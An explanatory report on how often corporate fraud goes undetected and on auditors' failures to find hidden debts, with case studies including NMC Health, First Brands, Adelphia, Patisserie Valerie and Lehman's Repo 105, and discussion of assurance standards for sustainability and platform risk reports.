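The published figures imply about 51 restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) among the 353 Andersen clients, a rate of 14.4%, and 117 among the other 2,404 companies, a rate of 4.9%. The second rate is 34% of the first. The researchers made the same calculation for three other measures.

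| Measure of fraud or misreporting | Cases in both groups | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds revealed directly or indirectly by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues consider the first two measures the most reliable, because a new auditor is well placed to find such problems. Combining the two, they estimate that 33% of corporate frauds are detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later detected, so they estimate that about 10% were committing one, detected or not.

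The auditor-detected measure rests on only 21 frauds, about 7 at Andersen's former clients and 14 elsewhere. If 2 of those 7 had stayed hidden, the estimated share would have been 41% instead of 29%.

The first assumption looks surprising, given Andersen's reputation after Enron, but reasonable evidence supports it. On eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more likely to be fraudulent than others. They had more debt, and more of them were utilities, but the estimates hardly changed when the researchers removed particular industries or regions.

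The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. If the gap existed only because Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud, it should have persisted. It disappeared for restatements and SEC releases. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was still 63%. That is statistically indistinguishable from no gap, but it is based on only 53 cases, so the lawsuit estimate deserves less confidence than the one for restatements.

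The second assumption is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them to a new firm, and even a determined search would have missed some frauds. The estimate is therefore likely to overstate the share of fraud that is normally detected. If the extra scrutiny exposed only half of the fraud at former Andersen clients, that share would be about 17%, half of 33%. For this reason, the researchers present their figure for undetected fraud as a minimum.

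The method could also overstate misreporting. A new auditor who takes over from a disgraced firm has good reason to insist on correcting borderline accounting that it might have accepted from a client it knew well, so some of the extra restatements could reflect stricter judgement of the same facts. Restatements also cover much more than fraud. When applied to restatements, the method implies that 41% of large companies misreport in an average year, even with clerical errors excluded. *Fraud Power Laws* cites a separate estimate by Zakolyukina that 10% to 22% of firms misreport annually. The studies use different definitions, but the gap between their estimates suggests treating any single percentage with caution.

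None of these estimates is specific to omissions, for which the method is weakest. In the researchers' earlier set of lawsuits, 35% of the securities violations consisted of leaving out information about some other breach of the law. For example, the auction house Sotheby's did not tell shareholders that part of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Its accounts broke no accounting rule, so a new auditor had no particular reason to find the problem. Dyck and colleagues think it unlikely that the scrutiny after Enron exposed all such failures to disclose. If they are right, the share that normally comes to light may be well below the 47% estimated for lawsuits as a whole.

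Checking for unrecorded debt is part of the new auditor's job, but a fresh look helps less with this than with challenging an aggressive estimate. The new auditor can reconsider every judgement in the books, but starts the search for a missing loan with the same ledger, list of banks and answers from managers as the previous auditor.

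## Companies whose debts stayed hidden from their auditors

A loan that a company leaves out of its accounts still appears in the lender's records. In the four cases below, banks, financiers or other outsiders held records that the company's bookkeepers did not control. These records help an auditor only if the auditor obtains them unaltered and compares them with the books.

All four companies failed, so these cases can't show how often audits miss hidden debts. They also differ in how much has been established about the auditor.

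| Company | Auditor | What the case against the auditor rests on |
|---|---|---|
| NMC Health | EY | Allegations argued at a full trial, then a settlement with no judgment and no admission |
| First Brands | BDO | Allegations in a lawsuit, and an examiner's report that he calls incomplete |
| Adelphia | Deloitte | Regulator's findings that the firm neither admitted nor denied, and a finding against the lead partner that he contested and lost |
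| Patisserie Valerie | Grant Thornton | Regulator's findings, with failures that the firm accepted |

### NMC Health

NMC Health ran private hospitals in the United Arab Emirates and listed its shares in London in 2012. In 2017 it joined the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London exchange. In December 2019 the short seller Muddy Waters questioned its finances, and the shares fell by almost a third in a day. NMC later disclosed more than $4 billion of hidden debt and collapsed in April 2020, according to The National's *NMC Health withdraws £2bn UK lawsuit against EY* (2026). EY had given a clean opinion on NMC's accounts for every year from 2012 to 2018.

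NMC's administrators, insolvency specialists from Alvarez & Marsal who took over the company, sued EY for £1.94 billion plus interest. According to *NMC Health v EY*, an article for the law firm DAC Beachcroft (Bubb Humfryes, 2026), they alleged that senior managers in effect kept two sets of books, which inflated NMC's results and concealed transactions that enriched insiders. NMC apparently funded those transactions with large undisclosed debts, many of which the parent company had guaranteed.

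Most of the claim concerned undisclosed guarantees. The usual search for unrecorded liabilities is poorly suited to finding guarantees because they produce no invoice and usually no payment. Outside the company, each lender had the signed guarantee on file.

According to Accountancy Age's *EY faces £2bn lawsuit over “extremely serious” audit failings at NMC Health*, the administrators accused EY of failing to control its communications with NMC's banks and so allowing executives to manipulate statements before EY used them. The Marcum order describes similar interference with letters to lenders. NMC's administrators also argued that EY would have found evidence of fraud if it had scrutinised the general ledger, the company's master record of transactions.

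In their closing arguments, the administrators claimed that EY had misled its regulator into believing it had a complete list of NMC's transactions and manual journal entries, according to City AM's *EY accused of missing ‘red flag’ in NMC collapse*. EY denied this. If the allegation is true, EY was testing an incomplete list of entries. But the ledger was NMC's own record, and a company with two sets of books could have supplied a complete ledger that still omitted the loans.

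The regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), began investigating EY's audits of NMC in 2020. When the trial opened, the administrators' lawyers quoted from the FRC's 563-page provisional report. According to one extract, EY ignored a "very significant inconsistency" between NMC's reported debts and a creditor's statement, which "should have prompted major investigation". EY told the court that it had "comprehensively challenged" these provisional conclusions, so they should be treated as allegations.

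EY's main defence was that NMC's own people had deceived it. A spokesperson described a fraud by more than eighty key individuals, including former principal shareholders and directors, designed to evade the audit. The firm argued that it had no duty to uncover such a fraud and could not have done so. It also argued that EY Middle East, a separate legal entity in the same network, had done most of the audit work. The British firm said it had only planned, supervised and reviewed that work, and was liable for the local firm's mistakes only if it had supervised badly.

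Collusion on this scale would explain why NMC's staff, records and board minutes all agreed. It explains less about the creditor's statement. If the FRC's extract is accurate, that statement contradicted the accounts and reached EY despite the attempt to hide the debt. The important question is then how EY resolved the contradiction, and no court or regulator has published an answer.

The trial took 15 weeks between May and October 2025. NMC withdrew its claim before the judge, Dame Clare Moulder, could rule, and a court order dated 29 January 2026 awarded neither damages nor costs. The administrators said that the settlement involved no admission of liability and that its terms were confidential. Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026) reported that their next filing at Companies House, the British company register, listed £105.5 million from settled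 legal claims, and that people familiar with the matter identified this as EY's payment.

That is about 5% of the £1.94 billion. Outside investors had financed the lawsuit. Bubb Humfryes calculates from the administrators' filing that the investors got about £48 million back, plus a return of about £22 million. Together these payments were two-thirds of the settlement.

Bubb Humfryes lists four questions that the judgment could have answered:

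- How sophisticated does a fraud have to be before an auditor is not liable for missing it?
- How much can the auditor of a group rely on the work of the firms that audit its subsidiaries?
- If the auditor is liable, how far should damages fall because the company's own managers committed the fraud?
- If the people an auditor would have warned were part of the fraud, what losses would a warning have prevented?

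He thinks the small settlement suggests that the parties saw serious merit in EY's arguments. That is a reasonable reading, but the last two questions concern money, not the quality of the audit. A claimant with strong evidence of a careless audit might still accept 5% if it feared the judge would find that a warning would have changed little.

He also argues that the banks that lent to NMC, led by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, were much better placed to investigate it than EY. Each bank knew about its own loan, but a bank can't see what a company has borrowed elsewhere, whereas an auditor can write to every lender on its list and add up the replies. The banks' knowledge therefore doesn't replace the auditor's search, although it may reduce a court's sympathy for them as creditors.

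The FRC's investigation was still open during the closing arguments, and the regulator appears not to have published a decision on NMC since. It sanctioned EY in July 2026 over a different company, the furniture retailer Made.com, for the audit of its 2021 accounts (FRC, *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle*, 2026).

### The watchdog at the Kingston Cotton Mill

Bubb Humfryes frames the first of the four questions as where the line falls between a "watchdog" auditor and a "bloodhound" investigator, a contrast that comes from an English case of 1896. The manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill Company had overstated its stock of cotton and yarn for years, and the auditors had accepted the figures he certified. After the company failed, its liquidator tried to make the auditors repay dividends the company had paid out of profits it never earned.

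The Court of Appeal held that the auditors were not liable. Lord Justice Lopes said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". An auditor who took reasonable care could believe the company's trusted employees unless something aroused suspicion. Lord Justice Lindley accepted that the auditors could have added the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracted the sales, and that the result would have called for an explanation. But he did not think they had a duty to make this calculation.

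The Kingston manager invented assets rather than omitting debts. But the permission for auditors to rely on trusted employees matters more for omissions, because often only those employees know what is missing. Later courts have expected more of auditors. In the Thomas Gerrard case of 1967, an English judge held auditors liable after they noticed altered invoices and accepted the managing director's explanation. He said the standard of reasonable care had become stricter since 1896. Modern fraud standards also require auditors to set aside any belief that management is honest.

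An auditor's duty to follow up suspicious evidence is therefore fairly clear. The courts have given much less guidance on how hard an auditor must look when a group of managers has removed that evidence, and a judgment on NMC might have provided some.

### First Brands

First Brands, a car-parts company based in Cleveland, sold brakes, windscreen wipers and spark plugs. Patrick James founded it in 2013 and expanded it by buying other brands with borrowed money. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with more than $11.5 billion of liabilities, according to Accounting Today's *First Brands creditor sues auditor BDO over missed red flags*. These included $6 billion of long-term debt and at least $2.3 billion of off-balance-sheet financing, which is money a company raises without showing a debt on its balance sheet.

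Much of this financing came from factoring, in which a company sells its customers' unpaid invoices to a financier for immediate cash. If the sale is genuine and the customer pays the financier, the company may have no debt to record. But a false invoice can hide a debt. Suppose a shop owes a parts maker $1 million, and someone lists the invoice as $3 million in the spreadsheet sent to the financier. The financier pays the parts maker almost $3 million, the shop later pays the financier $1 million, and the parts maker has to find the other $2 million. The parts maker in effect has a $2 million loan, but its balance sheet shows neither the loan nor the invoice it sold.

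Published totals for First Brands' off-balance-sheet financing range from $2.3 billion to $4.6 billion, probably because they measure different things. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes "critical" to First Brands alleged fraud* gives $2.3 billion as the estimated amount that First Brands owed to outside financiers under factoring programmes. *First Brands Group After the Fall*, an October 2025 commentary by the credit research firm Octus, gives $4.6 billion for off-balance-sheet financing "tied to affiliate debtors". It discusses loans to special purpose vehicles, separate companies that borrow against particular assets such as inventory. If the larger total adds these loans to the factoring, the loans come to about $2.3 billion, but neither source shows that calculation.

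The total was also uncertain when Octus wrote, because First Brands could give the balances of three of the loan facilities only as of 31 July, two months before it filed. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Owner Wants Examiner to Expand Probe to Funders* (2025) reports that the financier Raistone asked for an investigation into $2.3 billion that had "simply vanished". This differs from a claim that there was a debt of that size, even if both arose from the same transactions.

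The bankruptcy court appointed the lawyer Martin De Luca to examine First Brands' factoring and off-balance-sheet financing. In an interim report filed on 27 April 2026, he described "widespread fraud" against the financiers. According to his witnesses, First Brands staff put false invoice data into spreadsheets and uploaded them to an online platform, and the financiers typically didn't see the invoices themselves. First Brands also collected its customers' payments before passing money to the financiers, so it could repay one financier with cash from another. Some of the arrangements cost it 20% to 30%.

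European financiers, by contrast, were mostly regulated banks, and they often took invoice data directly from a company's accounting system. One executive told De Luca that European teams at Citi and BBVA had found problems with First Brands' information and turned the company down. This is a single account, but it suggests that outsiders who asked for better data could see that something was wrong.

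De Luca's comments on BDO, First Brands' auditor, are more tentative. He cited a former executive who said that the company switched to BDO because it saw the firm as "less rigorous", and that BDO's unsophisticated process let the company "do what we want with these guys". Witnesses also told him that BDO did not directly access systems such as Oracle, the company's accounting software, or consistently verify other information. Realtid's *Konkursade bolaget valde BDO för att det var "mindre strikt"*, a Swedish summary of the Financial Times' reporting on De Luca's findings, adds that BDO did parts of the audit remotely, and that First Brands in practice kept internal books and a second set with adjusted figures for outsiders.

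BDO replied that De Luca had neither interviewed its staff nor reviewed its files, and that his conclusions rested on "hearsay from individuals involved in the fraud". This objection is serious because an executive accused of deceiving an auditor has a reason to say that the auditor was easy to deceive, and only the audit files can show what BDO asked for and received. De Luca wrote that more work would be needed to decide whether the audits met professional standards. BDO maintains that they did, and that those standards recognise that an auditor may not detect collusive fraud.

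Financiers and customers both held records of the missing debt. The financiers knew how much they had paid for First Brands' invoices, and the shops that bought its parts knew how much they owed. An auditor who wrote to the shops only about invoices still in First Brands' ledger would have learned little about those it had sold. A much stronger test would have been to ask each financier for a list of the invoices it had bought and compare a selection with the shops' records. First Brands' payments to financiers might also have raised questions, since a shop that owes money to a financier can usually pay it directly. Nobody has established publicly whether BDO made any of these checks.

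On 29 April, two days after the report, funds managed by the investment firm Black Diamond sued BDO in Ohio, alleging negligence and misrepresentation. The funds had bought about $70 million of First Brands' senior debt and say they relied on BDO's audits. They argue that a properly sceptical auditor would have noticed the heavy use of factoring and hundreds of millions of dollars in transfers to James's personal trust. BDO says the suit has no merit. BDO's files could become evidence if the case goes far enough.

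Federal prosecutors had already charged James and his brother Edward in January with conspiracy to commit bank fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to CBS News' *First Brands founder Patrick James and brother Edward indicted on fraud charges*, the indictment covers 2018 to 2025 and includes an allegation that they hid substantial liabilities from lenders. Both brothers deny wrongdoing, but two other former executives have pleaded guilty. James also disputes the examiner's account of $720 million in transfers to entities connected to him. He says the transfers appear in the company's ledger and that De Luca left out about $600 million that came back.

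A full official account of BDO's work may never appear. De Luca asked to raise his investigation's budget from $7 million to $10 million, and the judge refused in June (Bloomberg Law, *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe*, 2026). In August the court rejected the company's plan to pay creditors from the proceeds of future lawsuits (Claims Journal, *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge*, 2026). The judge converted the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation (Law360, *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*), and a trustee now has to decide which claims are worth pursuing.

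### Adelphia

The auditor of Adelphia Communications already had a record of the missing debt. The family of Adelphia's founder, John Rigas, controlled the company, which was one of the largest cable television companies in the United States. Some of its subsidiaries borrowed jointly with cable companies that the family owned privately. Any of the joint borrowers could draw the whole loan, and each was liable for all of it.

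By the end of 2000, the borrowers had drawn the full $3.751 billion. The SEC's *Complaint* (2005) against Deloitte alleged that Adelphia left about $1.6 billion of this off its balance sheet, an amount equal to more than 28% of its reported bank debt. A note to the accounts suggested that the balance sheet included everything Adelphia was liable for, which would have reassured a careful reader.

The lending banks required annual audited accounts from each group of joint borrowers, and Deloitte audited those accounts as well as Adelphia's own. Deloitte could therefore have found the missing debt without discovering an unknown lender. It could have compared the $3.75 billion that the groups owed in total with the about $2.15 billion that Adelphia had recorded, then checked the loan agreements to see who was liable for the difference.

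Adelphia made other debts look smaller by offsetting them against money it was owed. It owed $1.348 billion to businesses connected with it and they owed it $1.351 billion, but its balance sheet showed only the difference of about $3 million. Both totals came from Adelphia's own records, so an auditor could have found this omission without outside evidence.

The SEC (2005) announced its settlement with Deloitte the day it filed the complaint. In a separate administrative order, it found that Deloitte had engaged in improper professional conduct and knew or should have known that Adelphia had not recorded all its debt or disclosed the omission. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to pay $50 million and to involve forensic accountants in planning its high-risk audits.

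Deloitte had rated Adelphia one of its highest-risk clients but, according to the SEC, failed to design an audit that addressed the risks it had identified. Asare and Wright's experiment found the same gap between recognising a risk and testing for it. Deloitte said its client had deceived it, but CFO reported that an SEC official disputed this, saying "Deloitte was not deceived".

The settlement left that dispute unresolved, but Gregory Dearlove, the partner who led the audit, contested the charges against him. The SEC barred him from practising before it as an accountant, and in July 2009 a federal appeals court rejected his challenge. According to FindLaw's *Dearlove v. SEC* (2009), the court held that ample evidence supported the SEC's conclusion that he had repeatedly acted unreasonably. This finding is stronger than one in a negotiated settlement because Dearlove had a chance to answer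 the evidence, but it concerns only one partner's conduct in one year's audit.

### Patisserie Valerie

Patisserie Holdings, which ran the British café chain Patisserie Valerie, announced possible fraud in its accounts in October 2018. The FRC's *Executive Counsel's Final Decision Notice*, which the regulator published in September 2021, sets out failures in Grant Thornton's audits for 2015, 2016 and 2017. Most of its findings concern revenue, cash and accounting entries, but those on cash also bear on debts, because an auditor who doesn't know about a bank account can't know whether it is overdrawn.

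Grant Thornton asked management for a list of the group's bank accounts and wrote to the banks about them. For one subsidiary, the audit file records that finance staff confirmed the list by email and that the "listing is deemed to be complete". But in 19 instances across the three audits, a bank's letter included an account that was missing from the schedules Grant Thornton used to audit bank balances. In 2017 a bank's letter also showed that someone had reactivated a dormant account, which management had not mentioned.

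Each of the 19 accounts held little or nothing at year-end, but they mattered as evidence of whether management's list was complete. If management leaves several empty accounts off a list, it may also have left off one with a large overdraft. The FRC criticised the auditors for not considering this, and identified a risk that they would miss undisclosed accounts and misstatements of "cash and borrowings".

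The banks' letters also gave balances, and these differed greatly from the company's. A bookkeeper can explain some differences with "reconciling items", such as a payment that the company received on 30 September and the bank credited on 2 October. In 2016 Patisserie Holdings reported £13.3 million of cash, and its reconciling items came to £17.3 million. If all those items increased the reported balance, the FRC's totals imply that, by the banks' own figures, the group owed them about £4 million overall, but some of the items may have reduced the balance. Many hundreds of the items over the three years were receipts that were undated or dated after year-end, and the auditors did not ask why they counted as that year's cash.

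Grant Thornton misread one of the bank letters. In 2017 a bank told it that the group had a nil balance and a £4 million overdraft facility, the right to borrow up to that amount. The auditors recorded the account as £4 million overdrawn. The mistake overstated a debt, but it also shows that nobody carefully compared the letter with the audit schedule, even though the letter was in the file.

Grant Thornton and its lead partner, David Newstead, accepted failures in their work. The FRC fined the firm £2.34 million, reduced from £4 million for cooperation and early settlement. Newstead paid £87,750 and is barred from signing audits for three years. The notice makes no finding of fraud by anyone at the company. According to the FRC, misleading information from management would not have been a defence, because the auditors received inconsistent evidence and didn't investigate it. EY, BDO and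 Deloitte all argued that clients had deceived them. That argument is much stronger for an auditor who received nothing suspicious than for one who had a contradictory document.

The company's announcement in October 2018 came after the British tax authority had asked a court to wind up the group's main trading company over a claim of £1.1 million. The company paid, and the authority withdrew its petition, but the group went into administration three months later.

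## When the rules do not settle what must be reported

According to the SEC, Adelphia broke existing rules when it left its joint loans off the balance sheet. In other cases, the rules allow a company to leave something out, or let it decide which matters are important enough to report. An auditor can then correctly conclude that nothing required is missing, even though readers may lack something they would want to know.

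### A loan that Lehman recorded as a sale

Lehman Brothers, once the fourth-largest American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. In the years before, it used a transaction called Repo 105 to shrink its balance sheet for a few days around the end of each quarter.

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a loan in two steps. A bank hands over securities, such as government bonds, and receives cash. A few days later it repays the cash with interest and takes the securities back. The bank normally keeps the securities on its balance sheet throughout and records a debt for the cash.

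In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash it received. Under SFAS 140, the American accounting standard then in force, a company that gave up control of an asset could record a sale. According to Accountancy Age's *E&Y “negligent” in Lehman audits, report claims*, Lehman reasoned that it had lost control of the bonds because the cash would not buy the same bonds on the open market. It therefore recorded a sale and no debt, although it had agreed to buy the bonds back, usually within seven to ten days.

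Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and equity of $50 million. It raises $50 million against bonds worth $52.5 million and uses the cash to repay other lenders.

| $ million | Before | After an ordinary repo | After a Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Liabilities | 950 | 950 | 900 |
| Equity | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Assets ÷ equity | 20 | 20 | 19 |

After the ordinary repo, the bank has replaced an old debt with a new one, and nothing else has changed. After the Repo 105, the bank has repaid the old debt and the bonds are off its balance sheet, except for a $2.5 million right to recover the excess. The quarter-end accounts therefore show a leverage ratio of 19, but a week later the bank borrows $50 million elsewhere to buy the bonds back, and the ratio returns to 20.

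Lehman published a similar ratio, net leverage, which left out some assets. From mid-2007 investors pressed banks to lower such ratios, but Lehman held property and loans that it could not sell without large losses. Its Repo 105 balance was $25 billion at the end of the last quarter of 2006, $39 billion a year later and $50 billion at the end of the second quarter of 2008, according to Kaplan (2015), a federal judge's opinion in *Retirement Housing Foundation et al v. Richard S. Fuld et al* on investors' claims against Lehman's auditor, EY.

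At 30 November 2007 Lehman reported net leverage of 16.1. Without Repo 105 it would have been 17.8, according to the bankruptcy court's examiner, Anton Valukas. In its working papers, EY usually treated a change of 0.1 as material when deciding whether to reopen a closed balance sheet, so Repo 105 reduced reported net leverage by about 17 times that threshold.

### What the examiner found, and EY's answer

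In his March 2010 report, Valukas didn't decide whether Lehman had followed SFAS 140, because he thought the accounts could mislead readers either way. Lehman had never disclosed its use of Repo 105, and a note to its accounts described its repos as financings, although it recorded Repo 105 transactions as sales. The note makes Lehman a less clear example of a gap in the rules, because a false description of the accounting is an error even if the accounting itself is permitted.

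He also concluded that the evidence supported "colorable" claims of professional negligence against EY, meaning claims plausible enough to put before a court. This is weaker than a finding that EY was negligent, although some press reports presented it as one. His most striking evidence was that Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive, told two EY partners on 12 June 2008 that the bank had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. One of those partners met Lehman's audit committee the next day. The committee had asked to hear about every allegation Lee made, but the partner did not mention this one. In July EY issued a clean review report on the quarter.

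EY replied that it still believed Lehman's 2007 accounts were fairly presented under US GAAP. The lead partner told Valukas that the smaller balance sheet resulted from the accounting rules and was not a motive for the transactions. In the later litigation, EY argued that its job was to look for material misstatements, not to second-guess its client's business decisions.

The investors relied partly on quarterly reports that Lehman had sent to EY. They included a chart showing the Repo 105 balance jumping at the end of the quarter and falling a few days later, and a table of the effect on net leverage. EY answered that nobody could prove its staff had read those pages or had a duty to, and that it had used the reports only to compare balance-sheet lines with the previous year's. Kaplan found some of this evidence compelling, and in September 2015 he refused to dismiss the federal claims before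 trial. He decided only that a jury could reasonably find EY's opinions misleading. He also thought that EY might well win on the separate question of whether Repo 105 had caused the investors' losses.

EY had by then settled the largest cases. It paid $99 million to investors in a class action and $10 million to end a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, according to Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with N.Y. for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015). The firm stressed that there had been "no findings of wrongdoing". An arbitration panel had also rejected a malpractice claim, finding that any wrongdoing was "overwhelmingly attributable to Lehman". The public record therefore contains strong evidence of what EY had in its files but no final judgment on whether it should have acted.

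The rule-maker, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, responded more clearly in 2011, when it changed the test for repos so that the amount of extra collateral no longer helps a company record a sale.

### Supplier finance, where the debt was recorded but not explained

Supplier finance, also called reverse factoring, left a different gap. In supplier finance, a company arranges early payment of the invoices it owes, whereas First Brands raised money on invoices its customers owed. Suppose a manufacturer buys €10 million of steel with 60 days to pay. A bank pays the steelmaker slightly less than the full amount on day 10, and the manufacturer pays the bank on day 180. The manufacturer gets 120 more days of credit than its supplier offered. It may still report the €10 million among its trade payables, alongside ordinary bills, so lenders who look only at borrowings will not count it.

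The search for unrecorded liabilities doesn't help here. An auditor who traces the payment on day 180 back to a December delivery will find the debt in the ledger at the right amount, so the completeness test will pass. The missing information is that the company owes the money to a bank, which could withdraw the arrangement, and the company would then have to pay its suppliers within 60 days again.

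Carillion, a British construction company that collapsed in January 2018, used such a scheme. The credit rating agency Moody's later estimated that Carillion owed banks as much as £498 million under the scheme. The company had reported this debt among its other creditors rather than as borrowing.

Before 2022, neither US GAAP nor IFRS had a disclosure rule specific to supplier finance arrangements. Companies applied general rules on liabilities and liquidity, and many disclosed little. In September 2022 the Financial Accounting Standards Board required American companies that buy through these arrangements to disclose the main terms, the amount outstanding and where it sits on the balance sheet. Most of these requirements applied from 2023, and a yearly reconciliation of the balance was required from 2024. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS, issued its own amendments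 in May 2023, for periods beginning in 2024. Companies that follow IFRS must also report how much their suppliers have already received from the financiers, and compare payment dates under the arrangement with those for other suppliers.

Neither change settles whether the amounts are trade payables or borrowings. But an American manufacturer that had the same programme in 2021 and 2023, and did not disclose it in either year, could have had complete notes in 2021 and a material omission in 2023. An auditor who tested completeness the same way in both years would then have had to reach different conclusions.

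### Does a duty of fairness reach beyond the rules?

An American audit opinion states that a company's accounts "present fairly" its position "in conformity with" GAAP. Whether these are one test or two matters most when the company has followed a rule but its accounts still mislead.

The auditing profession treats fair presentation and compliance with accounting principles as a single test. PCAOB's *AS 2815*, the American standard on the meaning of "present fairly", required auditors to judge fairness within the framework of accepted accounting principles, because without the framework they would have no uniform basis for judging it. When the PCAOB proposed to restate auditors' general duties, the Center for Audit Quality (2023) quoted this passage and objected to any requirement to evaluate fairness beyond the framework. An auditor with a separate duty to judge fairness could demand a different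 note from each client according to taste, and could be sued whenever an investor later wished for more disclosure.

The courts have read the duty more broadly, at least for the companies that issue the accounts. Valukas relied on a 2006 fraud case in which a federal appeals court said that accounts may be misleading even when they technically comply with particular GAAP rules, and that GAAP itself requires the statements as a whole to reflect the company's position accurately. In an earlier ruling on Lehman, quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern, Kaplan wrote that Repo 105 could have made the bank's balance sheet inconsistent with "GAAP's overall requirement of fair presentation."

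These positions are closer than they look, because the framework itself contains a general duty to inform. The American standard that applied to the 2007 audit, which the PCAOB still publishes, required the auditor to judge whether the accounts and notes were "informative of matters that may affect their use, understanding, and interpretation". IFRS requires extra disclosure when its specific rules are not enough for readers to understand a transaction. It also allows a company to depart from a rule in extremely rare cases where following it would mislead readers.

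Fair presentation therefore gives an auditor grounds to insist on a note that no rule requires. It gives much weaker grounds to insist that a company record a debt when a specific rule lets it record a sale. For Lehman, a note reporting $39 billion of bonds due back within days would have answered most of the objection without changing the balance sheet. The duty also covers only transactions the auditor knows about, so the dispute over who had read the charts mattered.

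### ISAE 3000 and the completeness of the criteria

Outside financial audits, there may be no equivalent of GAAP. When there is none, assurance providers commonly use the general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, which they have applied to carbon emissions, computer controls and regulatory compliance, among other things.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) sets out the standard's five roles. A responsible party answers for the matter under examination. A measurer or evaluator, often the same party, assesses it against the criteria. An engaging party hires the practitioner, who gives a conclusion that the intended users rely on. In a company audit, the company fills the first two roles, and the others are usually familiar. In newer kinds of assurance, someone has to decide who fills each role.

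Before accepting the work, the practitioner must determine that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Under ISAE 3000, criteria are complete if a report that follows them would not omit factors likely to affect its intended users' decisions. Criteria for a factory's safety report that leave out chemical storage would probably fail this test, so the practitioner should question them before starting.

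The test is easier for what the standard calls established criteria, which recognised bodies issue after a public process and which practitioners can normally presume suitable. Otherwise someone writes criteria for the engagement, and if the company does this, it can leave out a subject before the practitioner starts work. The practitioner is supposed to object, but to do so must form an independent view of what the users need.

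### Sustainability reports and the company's own materiality assessment

Rules only partly settle what companies must report on sustainability in the EU, because the published standards are detailed but each company decides which of them matter to it. Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, large companies use the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) to report on subjects such as climate, pollution and working conditions. The first group published reports in 2025 on the 2024 financial year.

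Each company starts with a double materiality assessment. A subject is material if the company has significant effects on people or the environment in that area, or if the subject could significantly affect the company's finances. Companies usually list possible impacts, risks and opportunities, score each for severity and likelihood, and report on those above a threshold. Suppose a clothing company sets the threshold at 3 out of 5 and scores water pollution at its suppliers' dye works at 2.9. If the score was reasonable, the company can leave out most of the detailed information on water pollution and still comply. Under the 2023 version of the standards, a company that decided climate change was not material had to explain why in detail. For other subjects an explanation was optional, so a reader might not learn how close the score had been to the threshold.

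The directive addresses this by extending the assurance provider's work to the process the company used to identify what to report. The provider gives only limited assurance, however. In many first-year reports, it states that it gained an understanding of the process, but not in order to conclude whether the process or its outcome was effective. It then evaluates whether the process matched the company's description. For the clothing company, the provider would check that staff had consulted the groups named in the report and applied the stated threshold. It would not necessarily ask an independent expert whether 2.9 should have been 4.

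Most of the first conclusions appear to have been unqualified. Where providers added comments, they often drew attention to uncertain estimates and to how companies had interpreted new rules. These results are weak evidence that the reports were complete, because limited assurance seldom reveals a subject the company has screened out.

ISSA 5000, which the IAASB published in November 2024, is the first international standard written for sustainability assurance as a whole. It applies to reports on periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 and covers both limited and reasonable assurance. Even in a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner must understand how the company chose what to report. The standard also separates the company's materiality assessment from the practitioner's materiality, which is the size of error that would matter in the reported information. Without this separation,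 a practitioner could set a careful threshold for errors in the carbon figures and never examine why the report has no figures on water.

The EU then cut back the regime before most companies had used it. In April 2025 it postponed the first reports from later groups of companies by two years. A directive that the Council approved in February 2026 limits the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. It also drops the plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance. In December 2025 EFRAG, which drafts the standards, proposed cutting the mandatory data points by 61% and simplifying the materiality assessment.

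EFRAG's draft also makes fair presentation an explicit requirement. With fewer compulsory items as well, more depends on each company's judgement about what to include. With the loss of reasonable assurance, outsiders are less likely to test that judgement rigorously.

### Auditing a platform's view of its own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further, because it requires companies to assess their own potential to cause harm. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including illegal content and damage to fundamental rights or elections. An independent auditor then examines whether they have met their duties under the act.

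The act's list of risks is not exhaustive. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, found that Meta had divided the list into seven risks for Facebook and added a category for deceptive and misleading content. A platform can therefore address everything on the list and still omit an important risk.

Nineteen services published the first audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of them and found that auditors had mainly checked the risk-assessment procedure, not whether the platform's conclusions were right. His main example is EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected YouTube's scoring criteria and thresholds, and recorded that the service had "appropriately identified and assessed" how deliberate manipulation affects its risks. It reached that conclusion by inspecting the reasoning in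 YouTube's own assessment. The equivalent in a financial audit would be to look for unrecorded debts by checking entries already in the ledger.

EY declined to give a conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on identifying and reducing systemic risks, and KPMG did the same on six for TikTok. EY said that the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold significant contrary evidence, but also that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in the act that permits such gaps and considers these the provisions that most needed an audit. FTI Consulting's audit of X supports his view. The Commission was investigating X over the same duties, but FTI completed that part of the audit and reported that it had "not seen evidence" of a robust and effective risk assessment.

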